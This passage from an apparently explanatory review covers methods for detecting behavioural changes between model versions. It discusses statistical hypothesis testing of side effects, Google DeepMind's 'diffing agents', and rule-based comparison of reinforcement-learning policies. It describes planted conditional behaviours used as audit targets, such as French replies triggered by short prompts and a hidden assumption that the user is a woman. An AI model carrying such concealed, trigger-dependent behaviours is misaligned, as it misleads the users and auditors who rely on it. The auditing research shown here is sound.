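Testing the patterns in this way brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. If the tester allows for 20 patterns and the agent proposes ten, the evidence threshold for each pattern is twice as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, sets the threshold by the number of patterns actually tested, and found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target. To keep the guarantee, its standard form hides the model's outputs from the part of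 the system that chooses what to test next, which receives only a rough grade of the evidence.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, take a similarly careful approach to comparing pairs of versions. Their software groups prompts by subject, and a language model proposes one hypothesis per group after reading about 20 pairs of answers. A second model then reads new answers one at a time, without labels showing which version wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis's description of either version. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the versions better than chance, after a correction that limits false discoveries to 5%.

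The method found side effects that nobody had planted. In one experiment, researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A conventional test based only on the model's yes-or-no answers to statements about its personality showed almost no change.

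However, a hypothesis can pass the test without identifying the main change in an update. It passes if it helps a judge guess which version wrote an answer, and it can do that even if parts of it are wrong. The researchers planted 36 personas in a Gemini model, one at a time, and ran the method four times on each. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona. But about a third of the groups of prompts produced a hypothesis that did not, and most of these passed too. They usually described something related but less specific. Even so, given one answer from each version, the judge's scores would rank the two correctly about 90% of the time.

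Whether a tester finds side effects also depends on the choice of prompts. When Pope and colleagues studied a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of their 135 hypotheses from personality prompts passed. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete facts about people and other subjects, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers.

### Agents that write their own prompts

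A fixed set of prompts cannot reveal a change that none of them trigger. In 2026, Google DeepMind described "diffing agents", language models that compare two other models by writing their own prompts. Each investigation starts from one of 50 simple requests, such as a haiku about a rainy Monday, and lasts at most ten turns. In each turn the agent can send new prompts to both models and get up to five answers from each. It receives the answers but not the models' private reasoning.

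The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it finds evidence that they differ. When it suspects a difference, it has to try other prompts, look for counterexamples to its hypothesis, and report what the difference is and when it occurs. It may also report that it found no difference.

These precautions are necessary because five answers per model is a small sample. Suppose two identical models each show some stylistic feature in half of their answers. The chance that all five answers from one model show it and none from the other do is 1 in 512. An agent that notices 100 such independent features has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one perfect split. Google DeepMind checked for false reports by giving the agent two copies of the same model. They were uncommon, and the team expects that a separate agent to check hypotheses would reduce them substantially.

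When the agents compared real models, they found differences that a standard evaluation would probably not test for. When asked how to make a weapon, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often called him Elias Thorne. Another model selected these examples as the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per pair of models, and the team only spot-checked the findings. The examples therefore show what the method can find, but not how reliable a typical finding is.

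To measure success, the team planted behaviours in one of two otherwise identical models. A hidden instruction made the model reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British English, but only if the prompt met a condition. The conditions ranged from common ones, such as the prompt being in English, to rare ones, such as the prompt containing a spelling mistake. An agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the condition, but only a quarter for either if its description was too narrow.

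In one run, the model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent reported the condition as under about 175 characters, and its report received full marks. In another case, the model changed to British English when the prompt contained a spelling mistake. None of the 50 starting prompts contained one, and one agent missed the change and reported an unrelated difference in how the models named themselves.

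The agents were much better at naming the behaviour than the condition. Google DeepMind warns that this may depend on the behaviours and conditions it chose, but a more general reason is plausible. A single answer in French is enough to reveal the behaviour, while finding the condition means ruling out every other property shared by the prompts that trigger it, such as their subject, tone and language. An agent with ten turns cannot rule out many. The adapters trained to read weight differences could likewise report a hidden topic but not the code that triggered it.

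The team also tested whether the agent needed the second model. It planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, and gave a similar agent access to only the changed model. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one example, the changed model used a different indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models reported the indentation but not its link to animals. The agent with one model reported that the cats and dogs in the model's stories were all called Barnaby. That may well have been true, but the update didn't cause it, and checking the old model could have shown this.

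### The missed assumption about gender

For an earlier study, researchers had trained a version of Gemma, a small Google model, to assume its user is a woman. Asked what to wear to a wedding, for example, it would suggest women's clothes. Both Google DeepMind and Kempf and colleagues tried their methods on this model, but neither method found the assumption.

Both methods did find other changes, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning but not the change its developers had intended. The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting, and Kempf and colleagues also found repetition and invented facts. In Google DeepMind's comparison, the model no longer pointed out that it was an AI when users asked about safety-critical matters.

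Kempf and colleagues blame the prompts. They first confirmed that the model assumed a female user when asked suitable questions. A language model then judged that only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring out this assumption. For each of those 57, the researchers drew 200 answers from each version. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between versions. At that rate, one would expect at most about four such answers in the original set of 1,000. A second trial with 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample gave the same result.

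The judge was also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female reader. Even so, the main explanation, that the behaviour hardly appeared in the data, is convincing for a fixed set of prompts.

It does not explain the agents' failure, because an agent could have asked about weddings. Google DeepMind blames the fine-tuned model rather than the agents. Training had damaged the model in several ways, and the damage was easier to notice than the assumption about gender.

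That doesn't fully excuse the agent's failure, because real updates also bring several changes at once, as the GPT-4o update did, and the most obvious change is often not the most important. The agent's instructions to stop after confirming one difference probably contributed to the failure, since fifty investigations can then keep finding the same few obvious changes. It might work better to give each new agent a list of the differences already found and ask it for others. A developer can also add prompts on subjects where a hidden assumption would matter, but only after thinking of the assumption.

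### Differences in ability and in preference

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the examples are disagreement states. Two agents can disagree because one is less capable or because they have different preferences, and a user choosing between versions will want to know which reason applies. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues try to separate the two in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021).

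They collect disagreements much as Amitai and Amir do, following each agent for ten steps. They then count a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choice. The method converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and the average of the two agents' largest shares must exceed 0.8.
- The agents value the disagreement state about equally, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
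- After the ten steps, each agent values the state it has reached about as highly as the other agent values its own, again to within 0.1.

Under the third condition, each agent's outcome is scored only by that agent's own values, so a disagreement stays in even if both outcomes score equally well, provided the other conditions hold. This avoids the weakness of the DISAGREEMENTS ranking, which can overlook agents with opposite goals.

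They tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. It can slow down and merge behind the other car, or speed up and merge in front. The researchers compared a cautious policy with four others whose rewards put increasing weight on making progress:

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Disagreements of preference |
|---|---|---|
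| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the cautious one did, and the other three merged in front. As a check, the researchers compared pairs of policies trained in the same way with the same rewards. These pairs disagreed in 1,843 to 2,910 cases, but none of the disagreements counted as preferences. The same was true of disagreements with policies that had trained too briefly to learn the task.

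The filter removes disagreements that have nothing to do with preferences, but it is very strict. It kept under 7% of the disagreements for the policy with a weight of 2, although that policy clearly followed a different strategy. For regression testing, a developer should also look at the discarded disagreements, because an update that makes an agent less skilful produces disagreements that come from differences in ability.

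The method describes the remaining examples by comparing the states the two agents end up in. It runs a statistical test on each property of the state, such as the car's speed, and reports the property if the averages differ significantly. It found that the cautious agent prefers states with smaller x, y, h and v (position, heading and speed) and larger u (steering angle). A driver would describe this as slowing down and merging behind. The description gives the agents' preferences but not the situations in which they differ, and an average can hide a preference that reverses from one situation to another.

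### Rules for where two versions differ

A decision tree can describe the cases in which two versions differ. It sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, so each branch is a rule. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents DeltaXplainer, which runs two classifiers on the same data, labels each case by whether their outputs agree, and trains a tree to predict the label. It then keeps only the branches that predict disagreement. For the online shop, an ideal tree would have one such branch, covering totals of exactly 50.

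The developer controls how detailed the description is. A shallower tree gives fewer rules, and requiring more cases in each branch gives broader ones. Either choice can hide a small region where the versions differ.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a tree's quality, can also mislead. Suppose two policies disagree in 200 of 10,000 states. A tree that always predicts agreement is right in 98% of states but doesn't show where the policies disagree. A more useful tree might contain the rule "lava directly ahead and a blue ball behind it". If that rule covers 150 states and the policies disagree in 120 of them, the rule is right in 80% of the states it covers and accounts for 60% of the disagreements. The developer needs both figures and should also examine the 80 disagreements the rule leaves out. If most disagreements are policy churn, there may be no short rule to find.

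Yao and colleagues use such rules to describe their diverging regions. Their classifier predicts which action replaces which, and they combine its output with an estimate of the consequences. For example, a fitness app could tell a user who mostly does cardio that lifting weights afterwards, instead of stretching, will improve fat loss. This explanation includes what changed, when, and the expected benefit, but not how often the situation arises.

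The researchers also limit how far a new policy can depart from the old one, instead of training it freely and then struggling to describe it. They give each departure a penalty and look for the best policy whose total penalty stays within a fixed limit. The update may then gain less reward, but people can understand it. This works for small problems where the software can choose each change separately. Feedback on a neural network's behaviour changes what it does in many contexts at once, so a developer has no comparable list of changes to choose from.

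Rules can also suggest why two policies behave differently. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) compares Pac-Man agents trained by two methods, PPO and DQN. Both kinds of agent chase ghosts, which are worth many points while they are "scared" and deadly at other times. The PPO agents played recklessly and ran into deadly ghosts. Rules extracted from the two kinds of policy mentioned ghosts about equally often, but the PPO rules rarely depended on whether a ghost was scared. A tester could check this explanation by changing only whether a ghost is scared and seeing whether each agent changes its action.

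Describing an update by its differences does not always help a user who already knows the old version. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave about 50 people decision trees that described an agent in a maze. Some trees showed the agent's action in every case. Others showed it only where it differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised, and showed "the same as Alice" everywhere else. Participants then predicted the agent's next move.

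When the complete tree was the same size or smaller, people generally responded faster with it or found the task easier. When it was about twice as large, there was no significant difference. The effort of recalling a rule seems to have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter description.

The familiar policy in that study fitted into three short sentences, but nobody could memorise a chatbot's behaviour or draw a complete tree of it. The participants also had to predict what an agent would do, whereas somebody deciding whether to accept an update needs to know what changed, which even a perfect description of the new version would not show.
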